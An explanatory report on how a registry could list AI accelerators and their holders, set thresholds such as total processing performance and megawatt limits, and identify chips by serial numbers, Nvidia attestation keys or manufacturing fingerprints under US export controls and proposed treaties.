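# Registering AI accelerators and allocating compute across institutions

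## What a compute register is for

A compute register is a list of the chips and large machines used for artificial intelligence and who holds them. Many countries keep similar lists for land, cars and ships. The body in charge of the list, the registry, could be a government department, an international agency or an industry association. Researchers and officials have wanted such a list to catch smugglers, monitor the training of very powerful AI models, check that states are keeping to a treaty, or share out public computers. A registry may also hand out resources of its own, such as identifying numbers or hours of computing time, and may do so through ministries, universities or regional bodies below it.

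### Accelerators, clusters and the firms that make them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of such calculations. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. The Nvidia models in common use in 2023 cost $10,000 to $40,000 each, according to an essay published that year in the magazine Asterisk.

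Training a leading model takes more than one accelerator, so companies connect thousands of them over a fast network into a cluster that can work on a single job. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 20,000-chip cluster at Amazon's cloud business. Eight Nvidia H100s in a standard server draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A cluster that size is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a power supply and permits, although Sastry and colleagues concede that someone could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

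Very few firms can make these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote their paper, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2020 it had roughly 90 per cent of contract manufacturing at the finest scales, and Samsung had the rest. To print the circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Some steps in making an AI chip have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59, according to a summary of the paper by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Data-centre accelerators are also made in small quantities, and were less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022.

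A registry that recorded chips as they left the factory could therefore get its first entries from a handful of companies. Later entries would be harder to collect, because chips scatter among resellers, cloud firms and their customers in many countries. Those market shares describe a supply chain centred on the United States and its partners. Nvidia's sales records would not include the accelerators that Huawei makes.

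### Four jobs under one name

A compute register can have four jobs: identifying a chip, registering its holder, allocating capacity and verifying the record. It can do one of them well and another not at all, but writing about registers tends to treat them as a single job.

Identifying a chip means distinguishing it from every other chip of the same model. Manufacturers already put unique numbers on advanced chips, and the Asterisk essay describes these numbers as relatively hard to remove. But nobody can tell from the number alone where the chip is or whose it is. Registration ties the number to a holder, and somebody has to update the entry whenever the chip changes hands, breaks or is scrapped. Allocation means deciding who gets a scarce resource. The National AI Research Resource in the United States, for example, gives researchers time on public supercomputers, and its staff can do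 that without knowing any serial numbers. Verification means checking the hardware, by inspection or electronically, to see whether the entries are true.

Malaysia's plans show how easily a government can take up one of a register's jobs and leave the rest. In November 2026 its trade minister described a law under which data centres would disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. Tom's Hardware noted in *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* that he had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Electricity figures cannot replace those checks. Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but neither necessarily draws its rated power, and the total also includes memory, networking and cooling. Based on what the minister has said so far, Malaysia would know the operators and the totals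 but could not tell whether a particular chip had left the country.

This gap is more serious for chips than for internet addresses. An internet address is useful only if other networks accept it, so its holder has a reason to keep the registration in order. Chip owners lack that reason because an accelerator computes just as well unregistered.

### Whose name goes in the entry

A cluster at Glomfjord in Norway shows how much an "owner" field can leave out. Tom's Hardware described the arrangement in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, drawing partly on Financial Times reporting. Nscale, a British cloud company, runs the site and bought Nvidia GPUs with the help of a $105 million loan agreement with Macquarie. Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented 2,304 B200 chips there and accounted for $24 million of Nscale's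 $33 million revenue in 2025.

An entry that gave only the owner would correctly read "Nscale, United Kingdom", but it would leave out Norway, whose authorities would have to let any inspector in. It would also omit the customer in Singapore, Spring, and its parent company in China, ByteDance. Nscale's own filing for a US stock-market listing did not directly mention Spring or ByteDance either. The connection appeared in a supporting document, the loan agreement, under which Macquarie required Nscale to monitor how the customer used the chips.

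At Glomfjord the owner and the operator are the same firm, but in colocation one company provides the building, power and cooling and another brings the machines. A Malaysian analyst, in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), said that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity. Sometimes there is also an intermediary. The Japanese company Datasection earns nearly all its AI infrastructure revenue through a Tokyo partner, NauNau Japan, and will not name the customer behind it, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Press reports have identified the customer as Tencent, another Chinese technology group. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in its database of AI incidents, notes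 that the arrangement broke no rule then in force.

It broke no rule because US export controls had mostly applied to the hardware. They require a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship the most advanced accelerators to about 40 countries, including China, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. BIS introduced the first of these rules in October 2022 and widened them a year later, after seeing Chinese buyers go through third countries, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) records. A licence requirement is not always a ban. In January 2026, BIS moved certain chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

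BIS earlier advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside the controls, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes how far BIS has now departed from it. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is the US measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of its operations. Suppliers must also find out how the data centre checks the ownership of its customers. If the data centre will not tell them, BIS will presume that they knew of the forbidden use, according to Holland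 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The law now depends on facts about users and their parent companies that a list of chip owners would not contain.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI researchers observed in 2020 that chips, unlike algorithms, are physical things that people can count, track and inspect. By 2023 several writers had proposed registering chips on this basis. The Asterisk essay, by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, sketched a list of every advanced chip and its owner, probably kept by a government agency. In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a narrower proposal in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. It said that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, and recommended that the bureau collect the data and inspect chips at random. CNAS guessed that a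 pilot would cost under $1 million, and a full programme $10–12 million a year, about 5 per cent of the BIS budget at the time.

The "international AI chip registry" that Sastry and colleagues described in February 2024 is wider in scope. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of a leading-edge AI chip to a common ledger, which auditors could use to find missing chips and determine who was liable. Chip factories, the firms that assemble and test chips, and large end users such as cloud companies would help keep the chain of custody unbroken. Each chip would get a physical identifier during production. Because so few firms make the chips, Sastry and colleagues expect such a ledger to show governments precisely how much computing power each actor has. They also think a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips" is unlikely, because any factory near the state of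 the art is so hard to build.

The registry would not show how chips are used. Most AI development happens on rented chips, so the paper treats reports from cloud providers about their large customers as a separate measure alongside the registry.

The nineteen authors did not all favour the idea. They did not know how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip, and they left open what privacy interests chip tracking might infringe, how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the information, and how far a registry could exempt small buyers. The last question is probably the easiest, since a register confined to industrial-scale holdings would contain few private individuals. Protecting commercial and strategic secrets is harder. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's collected reports on computing use would attract spies from companies and states. A complete list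 of who holds how many chips would surely attract them too, and exempting small buyers would not prevent that.

Later proposals mostly change who keeps the register and what goes into it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have the United States and its allies start a register among themselves as the first phase of a larger agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would record each chip's declared purpose as well as its serial number and ownership history. It also suggests a new international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the satellite organisation Intelsat.

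### Different purposes, different data

To enforce export controls, an officer needs to know where each chip should be, who is responsible for it, and who owns the customer. The record can be useful even if it is incomplete. CNAS argued that an inspection programme need not find every smuggled chip, because a large cluster takes thousands and diversion matters at that scale. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. A decent record of where chips were meant to be would narrow that range.

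For overseeing large training runs, the size of the cluster, who is using it, and whether all of it is working on one job matter more than serial numbers. The Asterisk essay proposed that developers register big training runs in advance, stating the model they intend to train and the safety tests they will perform. A US executive order of October 2023 was a partial step, requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

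A treaty limiting AI development needs a complete register above all, since one undeclared cluster could defeat it. The register has to cover chips already sold as well as new sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on how to carry it out, would collect several years of past sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server manufacturers, and let foreign inspectors spot-check them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a second register, for data centres that hold no AI chips but could take them later. It rates both registers as highly feasible within a year. That seems fair for setting up a list and collecting declarations, but less convincing as a forecast of whether rival states would declare everything.

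Allocating time on scarce public machines requires much less information. Administrators need to know who applied, for what project, how many hours they received and whether they used them. They don't need to know the ultimate parent of a university physics department or the serial number of the chip that ran its job. A single database for all these purposes would have to collect all of this information from every participant, and the privacy and secrecy objections to it would be strongest.

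### What exists and what is only proposed

China already runs a national system of compute identifiers, and public programmes such as the National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC allocate computing time. The international chip registry, the treaty registers and the BIS register that CNAS recommended are still only proposals. The Chip Security Act, a US bill on verifying the location of exported chips, was awaiting a vote of the full House of Representatives in March 2026.

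Existing records of AI chips are scattered, and nobody has combined them. Exporters keep files on their customers. Under the November 2026 rule, US-headquartered companies that receive advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need no licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Governments in the countries where the chips end up might not see any of these records. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister told Parliament that he had asked Washington for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's AI chips so that his officials could enter them in a registry. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times article *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. His government expects to introduce a data-centre bill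 in 2027.

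## Deciding which chips, clusters and sites to register

Even with a list of importers, Malaysia's officials would have to decide whether to count each importer's individual chips, servers, clusters of connected servers, or the buildings that house them. They would also need a minimum size, since a register that included every gaming computer would be enormous and mostly useless.

### Chip, server, cluster or building

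The main reason to make the chip the basic entry is that it keeps its identity when its owner moves it to another server or country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for tracking chips ahead of buildings, partly because few factories make the chips. Buildings are also a poor proxy, because AI accounted for less than a fifth of data-centre power use in 2024 and most large data centres probably have no AI chips. Some would house classified government networks, whose owners would object to inspections. The drawback of registering chips is that the register would need many entries, each updated at every sale. The paper put the world's stock of high-performance AI chips in the low millions in late 2024.

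Registering servers instead of individual chips would cut the number of entries by a factor of eight for standard H100 machines. But technicians replace failed parts, so a server's entry goes out of date unless it lists the chips inside, which means the registry would still have to record each chip.

Clusters matter most for overseeing training, but they are machines joined by cables and software, so an operator can divide a cluster among several customers one week and recombine it the next. Any rule about clusters therefore needs a test for which machines belong together. US officials chose the speed of the network between them.

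Buildings are much easier to find than chips, and each is in a country whose government can let inspectors in. There are also fewer of them. A 2023 estimate cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* put the number of data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity at about 500. The paper accepts that a list of buildings may be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but recommends tracking the chips in agreements between rival states, because a state could hide a modest data centre.

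One register can combine these units. Each chip would have its own entry, with the building recorded as its location. The operator would declare the cluster and update that declaration whenever the machines were rearranged. The size thresholds would then determine which holders have to keep reporting.

### Total processing performance

To set a threshold for chips, officials need a measure of how powerful each one is. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP):

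TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Nvidia rates the main data-centre version of the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 again gives about 15,800. Much of the recent gain in chip speed comes from using shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that gain. TPP also leaves out sparsity, a feature that doubles a chip's advertised speed by letting it skip zeros when they make up half the numbers in certain calculations.

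Officials can add up TPP across a whole stock of chips. The limit of 12 million in the US rule of November 2026 equals about 760 H100s. The 2,304 B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary rented at Glomfjord have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each, or 83 million together, nearly seven times the limit. An earlier US rule used TPP to cap exports by company and country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, but the Trump administration has since abandoned it.

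TPP does not measure memory or the speed of the links between chips, and both affect what a cluster can do. It is also a theoretical peak that real workloads seldom reach. These faults are tolerable in a register because anyone with the manufacturer's data sheet can calculate TPP.

### What 10^20 operations per second means

The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 used a plainer measure. It covered any cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The order did not fix the bit length of those operations or say whether sparsity counted. Both choices change the answer a great deal:

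- On 16-bit numbers without sparsity, an H100 performs 989 trillion, or 9.89 × 10^14, operations per second. Dividing 10^20 by that gives about 101,000 chips.
- On 8-bit numbers without sparsity, the speed doubles and the answer falls to about 50,500.
- On 8-bit numbers with sparsity, the speed doubles again and the answer is about 25,300.

A company with 60,000 H100s was either below the threshold or well above it, depending on which performance figure from Nvidia's data sheet it used.

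BIS settled part of this in September 2024, when it proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) excludes sparsity, which rules out the lowest figure. It also counts a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, as two operations. Counting it as one would have doubled the number of chips needed to reach the threshold. But the proposal still allows "integer or floating-point operations" of any bit length, so the threshold could mean 100,000 H100s or 50,000.

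BIS also changed the test for a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre. The machines only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Two buildings with a fast enough link between them could therefore have counted as one cluster.

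The same proposal covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 11.6 days to complete such a run at its theoretical maximum speed, and considerably longer in practice. BIS was therefore asking only about clusters that could train the largest models of the day within weeks. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year.

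Companies would have emailed BIS every quarter about clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer its questions. They could have stopped after seven quarters with nothing new to report. As drafted, the duty applied to acquiring or developing a cluster, so a company could have stopped filing while still running the machines it had reported. BIS would have had a better record of new clusters than of existing ones.

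The proposal was still unfinished in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump had repealed the order behind it by 24 January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025).

### The one-megawatt site

Electric power gives a simpler test for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry of data centres that consume at least one megawatt, which the paper equates with about 1,000 H100s. An eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt would power only about 780, even before accounting for cooling. The registry would also include sites with no AI chips, so it would have thousands or tens of thousands of entries. China's national system of compute identifiers sets its threshold at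 100 racks instead.

Power is a convenient measure because utilities already meter it, but a fixed limit in megawatts gets looser every year. The paper estimates that computing per watt rises by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after five years a site just under one megawatt could do ten times as much work.

The paper rates both registries "High" in feasibility, meaning that they face no major technical obstacle. All its estimates assume political will on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. It describes its assumptions as "very optimistic" and reports low confidence in most of the ratings.

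A draft treaty published in 2025 has a far lower threshold than any of these. It would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, as Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes. Converted into H100s, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents per cluster | 16 |
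| US rule on remote access, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 |
| Data-centre registry | 1 megawatt per site | 780 to 1,000 |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | 10^20 operations per second, no sparsity | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 25,000 to 100,000 |

The highest figure is more than 6,000 times the lowest, mostly because the drafters had different aims. BIS wanted information from a few large American companies, which are easy to find and generally respond to official requests. The treaty's drafters were worried about a government that would hide its machines and might use many small groups of them. Neither figure would be very useful for the other purpose.

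A government can also count chips. A draft US export rule, withdrawn in 2026, would have put shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in the lightest tier, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. Customs officers would find such a limit easy to apply, but it is tied to one model, so officials would have to rewrite it when a faster chip came out.

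### How thresholds fail

Manufacturers can design a chip to fall just below a threshold. After the US controls of October 2022, Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips. BIS rewrote its criteria a year later. Nvidia then brought out the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so has a TPP of 2,368, just below one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The revised rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, to stop a manufacturer from selling one powerful chip as several weak ones. A register would probably give manufacturers less reason to design around a threshold than an export ban does, because they can still sell a registered chip. The registry could also list chips by name when they come close to the threshold.

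A threshold for each building misses a holder whose capacity is spread over several. Companies may spread it for ordinary reasons, such as the limits of a local power grid, and Google trained its early Gemini models across multiple data centres. The obvious remedy is to apply the threshold to a holder's total capacity. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a European precedent in chemicals, where suppliers must register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year. For chips, the registry would have to know which subsidiaries belong to which parent, or a company could divide its holdings on paper to stay below the threshold. Rahman recommends combining rules on training with registration of clusters above set levels of computing power, memory or both, and with tracking of the chips themselves.

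Chips sold before the register opened are harder to register. A register that began with new sales would cover a growing share of the world's computing power, since each generation of chips is faster than the last and factories keep producing more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that new chips take over a year to become a large fraction of the total. But older chips would keep working, and their owners would have little reason to register them. The paper suggests tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move small holdings into large data centres, where inspectors could count them. That might work for universities, but it would not bring in owners who bought their chips through smugglers.

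A threshold based on performance alone cannot always separate data-centre chips from gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090, sold mainly for video games and graphics, has a TPP of about 5,285, while the A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that many AI laboratories used, has 4,992. Any TPP threshold low enough to include the A100 therefore also includes the RTX 4090. US rules address some of this overlap by treating chips differently depending on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed them for data centres, but buyers can use a chip however they like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that registering consumer cards could intrude on privacy, and expects whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone pooling them in large numbers.

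A registry could handle these cards with a lighter rule. The shop would record the sale to a private customer and keep the order number, and the registry would stop tracking the card. A company that later bought such cards in bulk would have to register them. Shops with very large sales would need occasional audits, since someone diverting a shipment might be tempted to record it as sales to private customers.

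### When to drop old chips

A register that never deletes anything fills up with broken and worthless hardware. McKernon and colleagues propose that a registry of AI models should collect only what it needs. The same principle would let a chip register drop chips that no longer matter, judged by their age or by comparison with current chips. If the cut-off were a tenth of the TPP of a B200, or about 3,600, the register would keep the A100 but drop the H20. The H20 is newer than the A100 and has more memory than a standard H100, so a cut-off based on TPP alone would remove some hardware that is still useful for running AI models.

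Whether a register can drop old chips depends on what it is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year as researchers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. A treaty meant to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of ability would therefore have to lower its threshold over time and keep old chips registered. A government that only wants to monitor the most capable current models can raise the threshold and drop old chips, because the leading companies will be using far larger numbers of the newest ones.

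When officials are unsure whether to register a type of chip, they should register it. They can remove a whole chip model from the list in an afternoon, but tracing chips that were never registered could take years. An old chip's entry could also become dormant, with no further reports due unless a large holder buys the chip.

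## Giving each accelerator an identifier

Once a registry has decided which chips to list, it needs a way to tell them apart. ByteDance's subsidiary rented 2,304 B200s at Glomfjord. An inspector who counted 2,304 B200s there could confirm the total, but not that they were the chips Nscale had bought. Someone could have moved a few hundred abroad and replaced them with other B200s.

### What an identifier has to do

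An identifier has to be unique, and the registry should store the manufacturer's name with it in case two companies use the same number. The identifier has to stay with the chip through repairs and sales. Software has to be able to read it, because checking the chips at Glomfjord by hand would mean opening 288 servers if each holds eight chips.

The identifier should also be hard to remove and hard to copy. Copying is the more serious problem. An inspector will notice a missing identifier, but an owner could put a copied one on a substitute chip and present that for inspection while the real chip runs in another country.

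Nvidia's data-centre chips already have several identifiers, so a registry could start without hardware changes. These identifiers differ mostly in how hard they are to copy.

### Serial numbers

Every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with a serial number and a bar code (Nvidia, 2023). A warehouse worker can scan the bar code without switching the chip on. But stickers peel off, and anyone with a label printer can make another.

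Software can read the same number. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, the command-line tool for managing its GPUs, describes the serial number as globally unique and unchangeable. The tool also reports a 64-bit "per device identifier" and a universally unique identifier (UUID), which identifies the GPU and does not match any label on the board. One command lists the serial numbers of all the GPUs in a server, so an operator could collect them from thousands of machines with a simple script.

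If the driver is not running, an administrator can often get a GPU's serial number from the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard used to manage the server remotely. Some servers don't have one, and some controllers cannot list GPU serial numbers. Newer systems can return each GPU's part number, serial number and production date through Redfish, a standard interface. In Nvidia's sample output, a GPU has the same serial number as the circuit board that GPUs plug into. The repeated number may only be a placeholder, but it is a good reason for a register to store the part number as well.

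The operator controls the software that reports all these numbers, so a dishonest operator could alter the driver to print a different number even if the one in the hardware is permanent. Serial numbers are still good enough for bookkeeping when owners are mostly honest. They would let the registry notice that two sites had reported the same chip, or trace a chip seized by customs back to its first buyer.

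### Private keys inside the chip

Anyone who has read a chip's serial number can repeat it. A private key is much harder to copy because the chip can use it to sign messages without ever revealing it. Anyone may have the mathematically related public key and use it to check the signatures, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) works out how the system operates on an H100 from experiments, Nvidia's patents and its published code. Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses on the chip during manufacturing, and only a security processor on the chip can use it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the fused key in Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and in newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. The procedure for checking a single GPU is the same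 for both generations, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

Nvidia built this system for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company running the server. Hopper was the first generation to have it. A registry would probably have to rely on serial numbers for the A100, which predates Hopper.

The registry also has to verify that a public key belongs to an Nvidia chip, since a program on a laptop can generate a key pair too. Nvidia therefore issues certificates, which are signed statements of who or what a key belongs to. An H100 has a chain of five. The first three cover Nvidia's root authority, the chip model and the authority that provisions individual chips. The fourth covers the chip's permanent identity key. The fifth covers an attestation key, which the chip creates when it starts up and signs with its identity key. *EnclaveX*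 (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, also describes this step. Because each key signs the next certificate in the chain, a registry that trusts Nvidia's root certificate can check all the others.

Adapted from the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, a registry's check of one chip would go like this:

1. The registry asks for the chip's certificates. The GPU supplies the two for its own keys, and the driver supplies the other three.
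2. The registry checks the signatures along the chain. It uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, so that an operator with a doctored driver cannot slip in a false one. It also asks Nvidia's online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The registry sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip returns a report containing that number and up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
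5. The registry checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. An operator therefore cannot reuse an answer recorded last month.
6. The registry compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for that version of the firmware and driver.
7. The registry finds the chip's identity certificate in the register and records the date of the check.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of such a check, which include the random number, the hardware model, an identifier for the device and whether the chip started up securely.

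The register should store the certificate for each chip's identity key rather than its attestation key, because the identity key stays the same for the life of the chip. The chip derives its attestation key from a fused secret mixed with measurements of its firmware, so a routine firmware update could change that key.

### What a correct answer proves

A correct answer proves that something with access to the private key received the challenge and signed a reply. If the key has never left the chip, then the chip was switched on and reachable at that moment.

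The answer does not show who owns the chip, since a stolen chip gives the same answer as a purchased one. It also does not show where the chip is, because an operator can forward the challenge over the internet to a chip in another country, although timing the reply can limit how far away the chip could be. The chip's report also covers its firmware and settings but not its workload, so a chip forecasting the weather and one training a forbidden model could return identical measurements.

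The operator also has to cooperate. Nvidia's confidential computing works only in servers whose Intel or AMD processors have matching security features, and changing its mode requires resetting the GPU, so a check might interrupt a customer's job. If a chip doesn't respond, it may be in storage.

Some governments will object to how much of this depends on Nvidia, which signs the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the reference values. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned the company about possible backdoors in its chips, and that Nvidia denies there are any.

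A registry could reduce this dependence by adding its own certificate. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes spare slots on the ConnectX-9 network card where customers can install their own certificate chains. The same arrangement on a GPU would let a registry sign for each chip after inspecting it. But the document's 2026 edition rules out third-party certificates on the separate security chips that guard some Nvidia systems (Nvidia, 2026).

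Someone with physical access to a chip may also be able to extract its key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing does not cover. Gu and colleagues regard such attacks on modern GPUs as difficult and very likely to damage the silicon permanently. The risk of damage would discourage most smugglers, who need the chip to keep working abroad while they use a copy of its key to answer checks at home. A government with plenty of chips could accept ruining some for practice. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of security, machine-learning and policy researchers, concludes that such mechanisms need robust protection against tampering, possibly even by states.

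### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

No two chips are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences in the silicon that make some circuits slightly faster than others. Software can measure these differences in speed. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used only code in a web page to measure them between a GPU's processing units, and could tell apart devices with identical hardware and software.

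*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying AI chips by fingerprints rather than stored keys, which an attacker might extract. The manufacturer would run a test program on each chip before selling it and record the results as the chip's fingerprint. A trusted server would later have the chip run the program again and compare the new results with the old.

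If the fingerprint never changed, an owner could save it once and keep sending it after moving the chip. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that alters the test, so each chip gives a different fingerprint for each seed. The server uses each seed only once and keeps unused seeds secret.

In the test, processing units across the chip race to add one to a shared counter. The program records the value each unit finds, which shows the order they arrived in. That order depends partly on small physical differences between chips. The seed determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits first, and the program repeats the race over many rounds.

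Tee and Happel tried this on 24 H200s rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They registered eight of every ten runs as fingerprints and matched each of the other two to the closest registered fingerprint. The match was the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they used the better of two runs, every match was right (interval 98.5 to 100). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

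This is a good result for 24 chips, but a register would contain millions. If 1.2 per cent of checks went wrong, a registry that checked a million chips would have 12,000 false alarms to investigate. An inspector would also need to verify that a chip is the one its owner claims, whereas the experiment only tested for the closest match among 24 chips. Verification requires a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be, and fingerprints from the same chip occasionally varied a lot.

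Using a new seed for each check is also slow for the manufacturer. Weekly checks for five years would need about 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, the factory would spend about 100 minutes measuring each chip before shipping it.

Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have not established whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They also do not know whether an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprints, or make the program run faster. They want to check the chip's location by timing its reply, but a signal takes only about 0.2 seconds to travel through optical fibre to the far side of the world and back, so an owner who made the 2.9-second program 7 per cent faster could hide a move of that distance.

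*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) provides some evidence that a GPU's memory timings are stable. Alpay and Alpay measured how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory. The timings of an RTX 5090 hardly changed over six hours at full load, and every later measurement had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. But the five GPUs they tested were all different models, so they could not test whether the method distinguishes two chips of the same model. It did distinguish a V100, an H200 and a B200 by their memory layout, which could help a registry catch an owner who presented an older model as a newer one.

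For now, the fused key should be the main identifier for any chip that has one. Fingerprints would be worth adding in a treaty between rival states, where someone might try to extract keys. They would help less with chips already sold, because nobody measured those at the factory. An inspector could take a first fingerprint later, but would have to trust the serial number or key to know which chip it was.

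### Repairs, shared packages and rebuilt servers

The register should have one entry for the smallest unit that someone can sell and install as a working accelerator. That unit is usually obvious, but the B200 contains two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Alpay and Alpay found that its 148 active processing units divide into two groups of 74, and that reaching memory on the other side takes about 15 nanoseconds longer. Yet the software reports a single GPU with one UUID, and nobody can sell half of it. The B200 should therefore have one entry, with a note that it contains two dies.

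Operators can also split one GPU into several virtual ones, each with its own number in Nvidia's software. The register should not have entries for these virtual GPUs, because they are only settings that an operator can change between customers.

Repairs are more awkward because the printed serial number belongs to the board and the key belongs to the chip. If a workshop moves a GPU to a new board, the registry should keep the entry, add the new serial number and leave the old one in the history. Some boards hold several GPUs, whose entries would share a serial number. A warranty replacement has a different chip and key, so it needs a new entry linked to the old one. The returned chip's entry should stay open until someone destroys the chip, since the manufacturer might refurbish and resell it.

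Some repairs change a chip's attestation report without replacing the chip. Nvidia permanently disables faulty memory channels in certain Hopper GPUs so that customers can keep using the GPUs. This alters the measurements in the report, and older drivers treated the repaired chips as suspect. Nvidia had to issue an advisory telling customers to update the driver and explaining that the attestation failures did not indicate a security problem. To avoid accusing an owner of tampering after an ordinary repair, a registry should record separately whether a chip has the right key and whether its configuration matches the reference values.

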